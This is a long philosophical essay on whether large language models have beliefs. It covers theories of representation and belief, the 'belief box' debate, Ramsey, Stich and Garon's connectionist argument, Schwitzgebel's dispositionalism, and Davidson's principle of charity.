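# Do language models have mostly true beliefs? Belief without a discrete store, and the principle of charity

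## What it would mean for a language model to believe something

Any large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will readily produce the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." People who use these models tend to describe them as they describe each other, saying that the model knows where the tower is or thinks it is in Paris. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing four claims of quite different strength.

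The weakest claim is that the model outputs the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." A recorded audio guide can do that without believing anything. A stronger claim is that something inside the model carries the information that the tower is in Paris, roughly as smoke carries information about fire. A still stronger claim is that the model represents the tower as being in Paris, meaning that some internal state stands for that fact, the model uses that state, and the state would be mistaken if the tower were elsewhere. The claim that the model believes the tower is in Paris adds that the model takes this to be true. A model writing a story in which the tower stands in Rome presumably has to represent the tower as being in Rome, but it would be odd to conclude that the model believes the tower is there.

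### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the example "The cat sat on the", after which a model assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". The software then picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because this choice normally involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

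A neural network computes the probabilities from the text. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, so that the list for "Tower" comes to reflect the "Eiffel" before it. These temporary lists are the network's activations, and they differ with every text. The network's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the lists. Training sets the weights without any engineer writing a table of facts into the network, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

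*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the network on a body of text, often trillions of words long, and gradually adjust the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce five more, as if it were completing a quiz sheet. In posttraining, developers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good replies, and then on human rankings of its own replies, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

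Pretraining rewards plausible text, which is not always true. When a mistake is common in the training data, a model can predict well by repeating it. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that this is an obvious initial reason for scepticism. But Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because a model was trained to predict tokens, that is all it does. A learning objective shapes a system but doesn't fully describe the result. Natural selection rewards reproduction, for example, but animals also do many other things. Posttraining also adds some pressure towards truth, at least to the extent that the people ranking replies can recognise it.

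Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list several things we could mean by "the model" when we say it believes something: the base model, a single instance (the model together with the text of one conversation), or the model while it presents a particular persona, such as a helpful assistant. They started models reasoning about a case, split the reasoning into separate branches, and compared the beliefs they could infer from each branch. These beliefs shifted a good deal during reasoning, so it will sometimes make sense to credit an instance with a belief that the base model lacks.

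### Carrying information and representing

Philosophers define information in this sense in terms of probability. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that *p* if and only if, under the right background conditions, the probability of *p* given that state is 1. Others require only that the state make *p* more probable. Both standards are fairly easy to meet, because a state can carry information that the system never uses.

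Theories of representation therefore tend to add a condition about use, and Millière and Buckner show how researchers can check both conditions in a network. In their example, a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the model represents the subject as plural, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. Researchers can then erase only that information from the activations. If the model starts getting its verbs wrong, it had been using the information, and experiments of this kind have found this result.

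The two conditions still don't account for error. Suppose a frog's brain state usually occurs in response to flies and occasionally in response to bees. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution appeals to the state's function, which is what it was selected to do, by evolution in a frog or by training in a language model. The frog's state was selected for detecting flies, so it means "fly" and is mistaken when a bee triggers it.

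In the Eiffel Tower example, this raises the question of what training selected the model's internal states to do. Predicting the next token is a task about text. Millière and Buckner allow that it could give a state the function of tracking whether a noun is singular or plural, but on the face of it they do not think it suited to giving a state the function of tracking where buildings are. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued that posttraining can supply that kind of function, since it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They conclude that language models meet the conditions of each of the leading theories of representation, including those that require selection. Even so, they regard it as an open question whether models have beliefs, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the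 evidence for those inconclusive.

### Propositions, credences and two ways of believing

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "La tour Eiffel est à Paris" express the same proposition. Belief is an attitude towards a proposition, as are desire, hope and supposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) stresses the importance of correctly identifying both the proposition and the attitude. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, the proposition could concern killing humans or not killing them. An investigator who knows the proposition must still find out whether the system has it as a goal, accepts it as a fact or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

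Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that standard accounts relate credences to betting. On these accounts, a person with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise.

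A language model's credences can't be read directly from the probabilities it computes for the next token. Suppose that after "The Eiffel Tower is in" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and most of the remainder to "the" and "France". The remaining 0.3 reflects other ways of finishing the sentence and has little to do with doubt about the location. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, think that no one can derive the credence in a proposition from the probability of a token. They also distrust the alternative measures. A confidence figure that the model states on request is itself randomly sampled, and how often the model repeats an answer depends on settings that the user controls.

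These are good reasons not to identify a credence with any one output, but weaker reasons to give up on credences altogether. Smolin and Wilder treat the credence as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly, and infer it from many answers together. The probabilities that capable models state in words are fairly good indicators of that inferred quantity.

We can also distinguish the beliefs a person has from the judgements they are making. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. This is a standing, or "dispositional", belief. When someone asks him about it and he thinks "Paris", he makes a current, or "occurrent", judgement. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the weights would encode standing beliefs and the activations would encode current judgements. The parallel with sleep is quite close, because a model computes nothing between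 requests, yet whatever makes it likely to answer "Paris" is still in the weights.

It fits less well when a user says her cat is named Miso and the chatbot keeps using the name. The weights have not changed. The model gets the name from the conversation, which looks more like consulting a note than remembering.

People also believe things they have never considered. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Most readers had never had this thought but would have agreed at once. On the usual account, a person tacitly believes whatever follows easily from their other beliefs. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris also believes that it is not in Peru, that it is not in Chad, and so on. Nobody supposes that the brain has a separate entry for each of these beliefs, so a language model should not need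 a separate entry for each of its beliefs either.

### Three theories of belief

Representationalists hold that to believe a proposition is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role, which includes being available for drawing conclusions and planning. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept something like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To find out whether a language model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a representationalist would look inside the model for a state that represents the tower as being there, then check whether that state does more than produce one stock sentence. It should also influence the directions the model gives to a tourist and its answer when someone asks which country the tower is in.

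Dispositionalists define belief by how the believer is disposed to act and react. In Ruth Barcan Marcus's version, someone believes a proposition if and only if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on in his head. To test a model, a dispositionalist would vary the wording and the task, ask for a travel plan, insist that the tower is in Rome, and see whether the responses still fit the belief. Some dispositionalists require more. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to conscious experience, such as feeling surprise, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that on his view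 an AI system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has exactly the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as rational. If Heddy is boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of what she does. Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, with no prior knowledge of either. He called this radical interpretation. Smolin and Wilder have built a test in this spirit, though they take no position on whether interpretationism is correct. They infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case and use it to predict the others. The predictions are accurate for the most capable models and much less accurate for weaker ones.

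In practice, dispositionalists and interpretationists would collect much the same evidence, since neither needs to examine the model's internals. But interpretationists also require the model's behaviour as a whole to make sense as rational, so for them contradictions count more heavily against attributing beliefs to it.

### The belief box

Philosophers often describe representationalism as the view that to believe something is to have a sentence that means it in one's "belief box". The metaphor goes back to Stephen Schiffer in 1981 and became popular in discussions of Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the term as a placeholder for whatever role a representation has to play to count as a belief. The same sentence in the "desire box" would be a wish. The boxes therefore stand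 for different ways the mind uses a representation, and people can use the term without thinking there is a literal compartment in the head.

Some AI systems do have something close to a literal box for beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that surround a language model with text files in which the system records its observations, goals and plans in ordinary English. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town of such agents in 2023. The starting description of one agent included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and worked their suggestions into its plans. An investigator can open the files to see what this agent believes, and can delete a line from them. The files are a discrete store in the full sense, because they hold beliefs as separate items, each of which can influence the agent, change or disappear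 independently of the others.

A language model without a discrete store of beliefs has only its weights and the text in front of it. The first question is whether belief requires such a store. If it does, the case for calling the model a believer depends on what researchers find when they examine and alter the network. If patterns of behaviour are enough, the difficulty is Davidson's principle of charity, which says that an interpreter must find a speaker largely right and largely consistent. Language models often state falsehoods, in the same fluent tone as truths, and they contradict themselves, so it is unclear whether they can meet this standard. "Believer" may also be the wrong description, and a model may be more like an encyclopedia whose entries disagree, or a performer who can speak any character's lines.

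## Arguments over whether belief needs a discrete store

Philosophers argued over whether belief needs a discrete store long before large language models existed, mostly with humans in mind. Much of the argument depends on whether beliefs are "localisable", a word that can mean at least four things.

A belief might be stored in *a single place*, such as a clump of neurons or a group of weights that holds only that belief. Or it might be *separable*, meaning that it works as a unit even if it is spread over thousands of parts that also help to hold other beliefs. A separable belief can cause an action without its neighbouring beliefs playing any part, and someone who knew enough could remove it without changing the others. A word processor stores sentences this way. It may scatter the pieces of a sentence across the computer's memory, but it can still delete only that sentence.

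There might also be *a common mark*, an internal feature shared by everything the system accepts as true and absent from anything it rejects or merely imagines. An investigator could use this mark to tell what the system accepts, even if nobody could remove one accepted item without disturbing the rest. Or belief might require *no internal condition*, so that any machinery would suffice if it made the system behave (and perhaps feel) as a believer would.

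A discrete store requires separable beliefs, but not a single place for each one. Even firm defenders of stored beliefs don't require that. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) describes the attempt to match a belief with an area of the brain as "totally dead".

### Fodor's case for stored sentences

Jerry Fodor's case for an inner language starts from the way thoughts combine. The thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange both contain the concept of a tiger, much as the two sentences share a word. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whose view is close to Fodor's, argue that this is why both thoughts are about the same animals, and why people can recombine familiar concepts into new thoughts. Anyone who can believe that tigers are orange can also doubt it or hope for it, and a natural explanation is that all three attitudes involve the same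 inner sentence, used in different ways.

This is a good reason to think that thoughts have parts, but a weaker reason to believe in a discrete store, because a system could assemble structured thoughts as needed from a memory that contains no sentence-sized units. Language models recombine concepts freely in what they write, but that alone doesn't show whether their weights store facts separately.

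Fodor also held that beliefs cause actions, and do so because of what they are about. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give an example of what people ordinarily take this to involve. Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either belief, with the matching desire, would have been enough to make her go. Yet we assume there is a fact about what moved her. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, and her belief about e-mail played no part, though on another day it would have sent her there by itself. If so, the two beliefs must be separate enough for one to cause an action without the other.

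Unlike the argument about tigers, this one supports separability directly, though it is less clear how much. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attributes to Fodor and Mandelbaum an "industrial-strength" representationalism with four commitments. First, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge normally has a representation with exactly that content. Second, the representation is either present or absent, and rarely half present. Third, beliefs and desires cause actions by interacting in virtue of their contents. Fourth, each action comes from specific beliefs and desires rather than closely related ones.

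The last commitment is harder to defend when the beliefs are very similar. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three cheap bottles in the usual place, and so on. If nine features, such as brand, number and location, can each vary in ten ways, she has about a billion such beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, gives the name "Problem of Causal Specification" to the problem of saying which of them made her stand up. It would be strange to insist that exactly one of them did, or exactly 37. So it is reasonable to be confident that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part when the two concern different subjects, such as e-mail and research assistants, but that confidence does not extend to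 every proposition we could put into words.

Fodor's official test for beliefs is also less demanding than the industrial-strength view. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote it, a psychological theory posits beliefs if it posits states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. The test requires beliefs to be separable only if those generalisations include cases like Alice's.

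### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Beliefs that people have never considered are a problem for this view. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's examples include the belief that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox, and Dennett's example was the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. It is hard to see when anyone could have stored a representation of either proposition.

The usual reply is that people derive such beliefs when needed from a limited number of stored "core" beliefs. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who gives this reply must accept that nearly all beliefs are derived, and that we rarely have a stored representation of exactly what we believe. If even one per cent of Cynthia's billion beliefs about beer were core beliefs, she would have ten million stored representations about the contents of one fridge.

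The reply also counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a number divisible by 3. Anyone who knows this rule can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people who know the rule had no belief about whether 112 is divisible by 3 until they did the sum. They were disposed to *form* the belief, which isn't the same as having it. A person with two contradictory stored beliefs would even count as believing every proposition, at least if the derivation is quick enough, because in standard logic every proposition follows from a contradiction.

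A representationalist could answer by counting only some derivations, such as those people make without noticing. That would probably exclude the sum about 112 and the logician's trick with contradictions. But it is hard to say why only those derivations should count, except that they are the ones where we would ordinarily say the person already believed the conclusion.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose using response times to test whether a belief is stored, since deriving something takes longer than retrieving it, other things being equal. If a person has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, they should confirm the first faster than the second. They admit that timing alone cannot settle the matter, since someone may need longer to recall an old password than to judge that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush.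 Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the time needed for inference from the time needed to understand the sentence. The test could still provide some evidence about people, but it is hard to apply to a language model. A model runs through the same layers for each token it produces, whether the question is about the capital of France or about Jakarta and breadboxes, so everything it answers from its weights is, in a sense, derived when needed.

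### The chess program and the map

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early," and the tendency emerged from the rest of its computation.

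If the designer's remark is literally true, a system can have a belief that is neither in a single place nor separable. Fodor replied that the program never consults a rule about the queen as it runs, so it doesn't have to represent the rule. It does have to represent the positions on the board, because it computes with them. This seems fair for the chess program, whose designers kept the record of the board apart from the procedures for choosing a move. In a language model, the same weights determine both how the model processes a sentence about Paris and what it answers, so it is not obvious whether a fact about Paris would be more like a board position or the tendency to move the queen.

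Someone who rejects stored sentences can still ask what is inside a believer, because some internal representations do not divide into sentences. Philosophers including David Lewis and Frank Jackson have compared a person's beliefs to a map. A map of Paris shows that the Eiffel Tower is west of the Louvre, that the Louvre is east of the tower, that the tower is on the left bank of the Seine, and indefinitely many other things, without having a separate part for each. Moving the tower across the river on the map changes many of these claims at once, and nobody can delete the claim that the tower is west of the Louvre without also deleting the claim that the Louvre is east of the tower.

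On the map view, beliefs are internal representations that steer behaviour, but a single belief can't be separated from its neighbours. The view also helps explain unstored beliefs, since one map settles a huge number of propositions without listing any. It doesn't settle every hard case. If a map contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, yet someone who knows no geometry can use the map without believing that. Schwitzgebel also objects that nobody could bring an enormous map to mind all at once. Some part of it must guide Cynthia to the fridge, so we again have to ask which part.

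A single map also can't easily represent contradictory beliefs, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in Rome. Someone who holds both beliefs would presumably need more than one map, and a language model that contradicts itself might need many.

### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's small networks

Ramsey and colleagues examined the question using artificial neural networks, then often called connectionist models. Their argument was about human beings, but it is the closest precedent for the claim that a language model has no beliefs because nobody can find them in its weights.

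They first trained a network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions about animals as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". Each proposition was encoded as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit, with about seventy adjustable numbers in all. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". Training continued until the network gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one. The network had learned more than a list, because it also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

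They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Networks A and B differed in many numbers throughout the network, and no particular difference corresponded to fish having eggs. In an older kind of model, which keeps each proposition as its own node with labelled links, adding a proposition means adding a node, so the difference is easy to identify.

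Ramsey and colleagues combine this result with the claim that everyday talk about belief assumes "propositional modularity": beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions. We find it sensible, for example, to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. When Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume he may have relied on his belief that the village hotel is closed, his belief that the morning train is out of service, or both. But in Network A, each answer depends on many weights, each of which contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a part in its answer about another.

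If human memory works like Network A, then nothing in our heads fits the ordinary description of a belief. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and they concluded that it did not exist when a better theory had no place for anything like it. Ramsey and colleagues think we would likewise have to conclude that beliefs do not exist, a position called eliminativism. They argue only that this follows if minds work like Network A, and they thought it was too early to say whether minds do. Their claim covers only networks that spread their information widely, whose individual units don't stand for anything recognisable, and that scientists offer as accounts of thinking itself, not of the hardware beneath it.

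The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker evidence than it looks that the networks lack separable states, because two networks trained separately can end up with quite different weights even when they learn exactly the same list. To find out whether "Fish have eggs" is separable, one would need to look for the smallest change to Network A that adds the proposition, then check whether the other sixteen answers stay the same. Ramsey and colleagues do not report trying this, or trying to flip a single old answer. Researchers have since tried such changes on real language models by editing their weights.

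They considered whether a network might store propositions discretely in some hidden way, as a word processor does with scattered sentences. They conceded that this was possible and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to give a reason to expect it. That was reasonable in 1990, though it makes the argument depend on what investigators find. Failing to see separate beliefs when inspecting a table of weights is only weak evidence that there are none.

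Critics also suggested that the belief that dogs have fur could be the pattern across the four hidden units when the network considers that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this pattern is too short-lived to be a belief. Readers have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but rarely think about it. The critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, which is close to Chalmers's view of standing beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a disposition does last, but isn't separable from the others. A single set of weights gives the network all its dispositions, so we cannot say that the disposition concerning trains played a part in Clouseau's inference while the one concerning hotels did not.

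An experiment could make some sense of that question by disabling what supports one answer and checking whether the inference still goes through. But if both beliefs would support the same conclusion, Clouseau might reach it even without the one he used. So being able to remove a belief by itself is not quite the same as knowing when it acts by itself, and a network could pass one test and fail the other.

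**Does common sense require separable states?** The examples of Henry and Clouseau are persuasive, but they may show only that people sometimes talk as if beliefs were separate, without being committed to any theory of how brains work. The difference between Alice going to see her assistant and Alice going to send e-mail may be a difference in what she thinks about on the way, what she does first when she arrives, and what she would say if asked, all of which we can check without examining her brain. Most people have attributed beliefs to each other with no opinion about how memory works, and it would be surprising if a discovery about memory showed that they had always been wrong.

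Ramsey and colleagues also argue that people who believe that dogs have fur are not a genuine kind, although common sense treats them as one that supports useful generalisations. Indefinitely many networks could learn that dogs have fur, and the theory of networks supplies no useful description that applies to all of them and only them. But these networks all output "true" for "Dogs have fur" and make similar inferences from it. Spring-driven and quartz clocks have very little in common mechanically, yet nobody doubts that both are clocks. A dispositionalist would say that belief is the same sort of category. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that no useful neural description covers everyone who shares a belief, but they take this to support mental representations at a more abstract level of description. The three positions draw different conclusions from this lack of a shared low-level description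 because they start from different views of what a belief is.

If beliefs in a network turned out to overlap and blur into one another, it would seem more natural to say that we had been wrong about how separate beliefs are than to say that there are none. When astronomers abandoned Ptolemy's theory, they decided he had been badly wrong about the planets, not that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that no general rule distinguishes cases like this from cases like phlogiston, where scientists concluded that the thing didn't exist. They say it is a judgement call whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to the old one's objects. Frances Egan similarly notes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that tables and chairs do not cease to exist because a scientific ontology leaves out middle-sized objects.

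The argument can also be reversed. People plainly have beliefs, so either their minds are not like Network A or belief doesn't require separability. This reversal doesn't work for a language model, because hardly anyone is as sure that models have beliefs as that people do. But if it would be absurd to deny that people have beliefs because their memory turned out to be distributed, then distributed memory can't by itself be a reason to deny that a model has beliefs.

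### Judging belief by dispositions

Schwitzgebel instead drops the internal condition. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he asks us to imagine an alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as possible. It recoils at an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Most of us would also deny that belief to a creature built as much like us as possible if it had no tendency at all to avoid, criticise or dislike the dungarees.

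He supports this by considering what we use the word "believe" for. Suppose we discovered that some of our friends had a different internal architecture, and we decided to say that they "schmelieve" things instead of believing them. We would immediately want another word for what believing and schmelieving have in common, because we rely on that to predict which birthday present a friend will like. That word would be more useful than either of the others, and it is what we should have meant by "believe" in the first place.

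For Schwitzgebel, a belief is like a personality trait. An extravert is disposed to act and feel in certain ways, and the brain need not contain a separate mechanism for extraversion. He thinks belief comes in degrees, as traits do. In one of his examples, a mother says that her son does not smoke marijuana. But she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she is apt to tell her therapist that she is worried. He would say that she partly believes what she says and partly doesn't, and that once we have described how she is disposed to act and feel, there is nothing further to find out about whether she believes it.

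Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is much more to find out. On their account, the mother may have stored contradictory beliefs in different fragments of memory and may draw on different fragments in different situations. Similarly, a person who slowly forgets a name may keep the representation for years after losing easy access to it. Researchers could test these possible explanations of in-between cases, whereas dispositionalism describes the cases without explaining them.

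They also argue that dispositions cannot play the causal role of beliefs. A fragile glass breaks because something hits it and because of its molecular structure, not just because it is fragile. If beliefs are dispositions, something must likewise underlie them, and the best candidates are mental representations. Those representations, they say, would then play the causal role that beliefs were supposed to play.

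Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's most concrete evidence is that people are much faster, and make fewer mistakes, when asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a deck than when asked to pick out the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, even though these are the same cards. They infer that the form of the representation differs, since it contains a "not" in only one case. Similarly, someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did. A representationalist can say that the person has two representations of one man, whereas a dispositionalist seems able to say only that the person behaves differently when the different names come up.

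The card experiment is good evidence that the form of people's representations affects what they do. It does not show that each belief is a separable item in long-term memory, since the sorters could have built the relevant representation when they heard the instructions. Nor does it refute dispositionalism as a view of what belief is. Schwitzgebel does not object to studying the mechanisms behind belief, but says the result is a science of humans or mammals. A theory that includes those mechanisms in the definition of belief would rule out aliens and AI systems as believers without examining their behavior.

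Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define belief by the laws that cognitive scientists discover, a position called psychofunctionalism. One such law concerns how people handle conflict between beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell others that it was fun. Some were paid $20 for this and others $1. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did, apparently because they had no good excuse for lying and changed their opinion to avoid feeling bad about it. A language model might handle conflicting information differently. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that psychofunctionalists may for this reason deny beliefs even to AI agents that keep their memories as sentences in a file. If so, a discrete store is not enough for belief, whether or not it is necessary.

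Schwitzgebel once gave architecture more weight. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he wrote that if science could some day identify the structure a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school, he would abandon dispositionalism. That makes the view sound like a provisional one, held while the evidence is poor. But if the alien believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, discovering the human structure should make no difference, because the alien would still lack it. The argument from what we care about defends his position better, and it does not depend on neuroscience being messy.

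Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel has not improved on older versions of dispositionalism, either by adding dispositions to feel or by letting a believer match a typical profile only roughly.

His full view includes dispositions to feel, so he proposed a separate notion for language models, belief*, that ignores consciousness. In *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), he says that a model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, frequently says so when the fact is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. None of these conditions involves the model's weights or activations. He judged that the models of 2023 generally did not meet them. When he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model,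 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then technetium. The correct answer is cobalt. But it kept saying that Paris was the capital of France when he suggested Nice, and he allowed that it might believe* this.

### "No belief box, so no beliefs"

The argument from the missing store to the missing beliefs can now be written out:

1. To believe a proposition, a system must have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role.
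2. A state can play that role only if it is separable from the states that represent other propositions.
3. A language model has no separable states of this kind.
4. Therefore, a language model has no beliefs.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who thinks that models have beliefs must reject one of the premises. Industrial-strength representationalists accept 1 and 2, so for them, whether models have beliefs depends on what researchers find inside the model. They should be careful about what they count as a negative result because, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini note, a fragmented memory may contain several copies of one belief. An experimenter who deletes one copy and sees no change has therefore not shown that the belief wasn't separately stored.

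Someone who thinks of beliefs as a map accepts 1 and rejects 2. On this view, it matters whether the model has internal representations that guide its answers, but not whether each proposition has its own. Ramsey and colleagues attribute 1 and 2 to common sense and show at most that a version of 3 holds for some very small networks. Network A had four hidden units for sixteen propositions, so it had to use the same units for many of them. A model with billions of weights has far more room, but training may not use it to store propositions separately.

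The phrase "belief box" can also suggest a different argument, in which premise 2 requires a common mark of acceptance instead of separability. This is arguably closer to the original metaphor of separate boxes for beliefs and desires. Premise 3 would then have to be that a language model has no common mark. A failure to find separable facts would not establish that, since Network A has no obvious separate state for each proposition but still marks everything it accepts with a value near 1 on its single output unit. To find out whether a language model has a similar mark, researchers have to look for signals of truth in its activations.

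Dispositionalists and interpretationists reject premise 1. On their views, what anyone finds or fails to find in the weights could only show that a model lacks beliefs by helping to predict how it will behave.

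## Arguments that a believer must be mostly right

If behaviour settles what a system believes, we need a method for inferring the beliefs from the behaviour. Davidson's radical interpretation is meant to be one. He argued that an interpreter can't begin to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language without assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, and that this assumption can't turn out to be wrong. On his view, anything that has beliefs can make many mistakes but can't be mistaken about most things.

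### Two unknowns

Suppose a rabbit runs past and the speaker calls out "Gavagai!" (The example comes from W. V. Quine, Davidson's mentor.) Davidson thought the interpreter could tell from the speaker's behaviour that he holds this sentence true, or accepts it, even before she knows what it means. But she doesn't know why he accepts it. The sentence might mean that there is a rabbit, and he believes there is one, or it might mean that there is a wolf, and he has mistaken the rabbit for one. She could work out what he believes from what the sentence means, or the reverse, but at the start she knows neither. Malpas, in *Davidson’s Holism*, takes this interdependence of meaning and belief to be the central problem that Davidson's theory of interpretation has to solve.

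Davidson's solution was to fix the beliefs first. The interpreter supposes that the speaker believes roughly what she would believe in his place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out her reasoning in three steps, which come to this:

1. On Saturday at noon a speaker held "Gavagai!" true, and a rabbit was visible to him.
2. Speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them.
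3. "Gavagai!" is true, when someone says it, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that person at that time.

She gets from 1 to 2 by collecting more cases, as a scientist would. The move from 2 to 3 goes from what speakers accept to what is true, and it works only if they are generally right about whether there is a rabbit in front of them.

The interpreter then does the same for other sentences and revises her earlier guesses. Davidson adopted the logician Alfred Tarski's idea of a theory that uses a limited list of facts about a language's words to derive a statement like 3 for every sentence in the language. Because the same words appear in many sentences, misinterpreting a word in one sentence leads to mistakes about others. An interpreter who took the German word "Schnee" to mean grass would soon meet people who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee."

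She could also fix the speaker's beliefs by assuming that he is always wrong, but this would do little to narrow down what he means. There are usually only a few conspicuous things in front of him that he could be truly reporting with "Gavagai!", but there are countless things he could be falsely reporting.

### The two principles of charity

Davidson's assumption is the principle of charity, and he later divided it into two.

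The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker's beliefs, desires and actions largely consistent with one another. Davidson wrote that if we are certain a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we are probably wrong to take a remark of hers as showing that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu. He thought this because a belief's logical relations to other beliefs are part of what makes it the belief it is, not because people seldom contradict themselves. A state with none of the obvious consequences of "Honolulu is west of Tahiti" would therefore not be that belief.

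Davidson allowed for irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he suggested that a mind can have weakly separated territories, so that attitudes in different territories need not conflict directly. This is close to the idea that a believer's memory is fragmented, but each territory must still be fairly consistent internally.

Under the principle of correspondence, an interpreter assumes that the speaker is reacting to whatever she would react to in his place. The principle applies most directly to sentences about what is in plain view. The further a subject is from what the speaker can perceive, the more ways he could reasonably be mistaken about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Davidson's occasional talk of maximising agreement misleading for this reason. If the interpreter's knowledge of the speaker's history makes a false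 belief more reasonable to attribute than a true one, she should attribute the false one.

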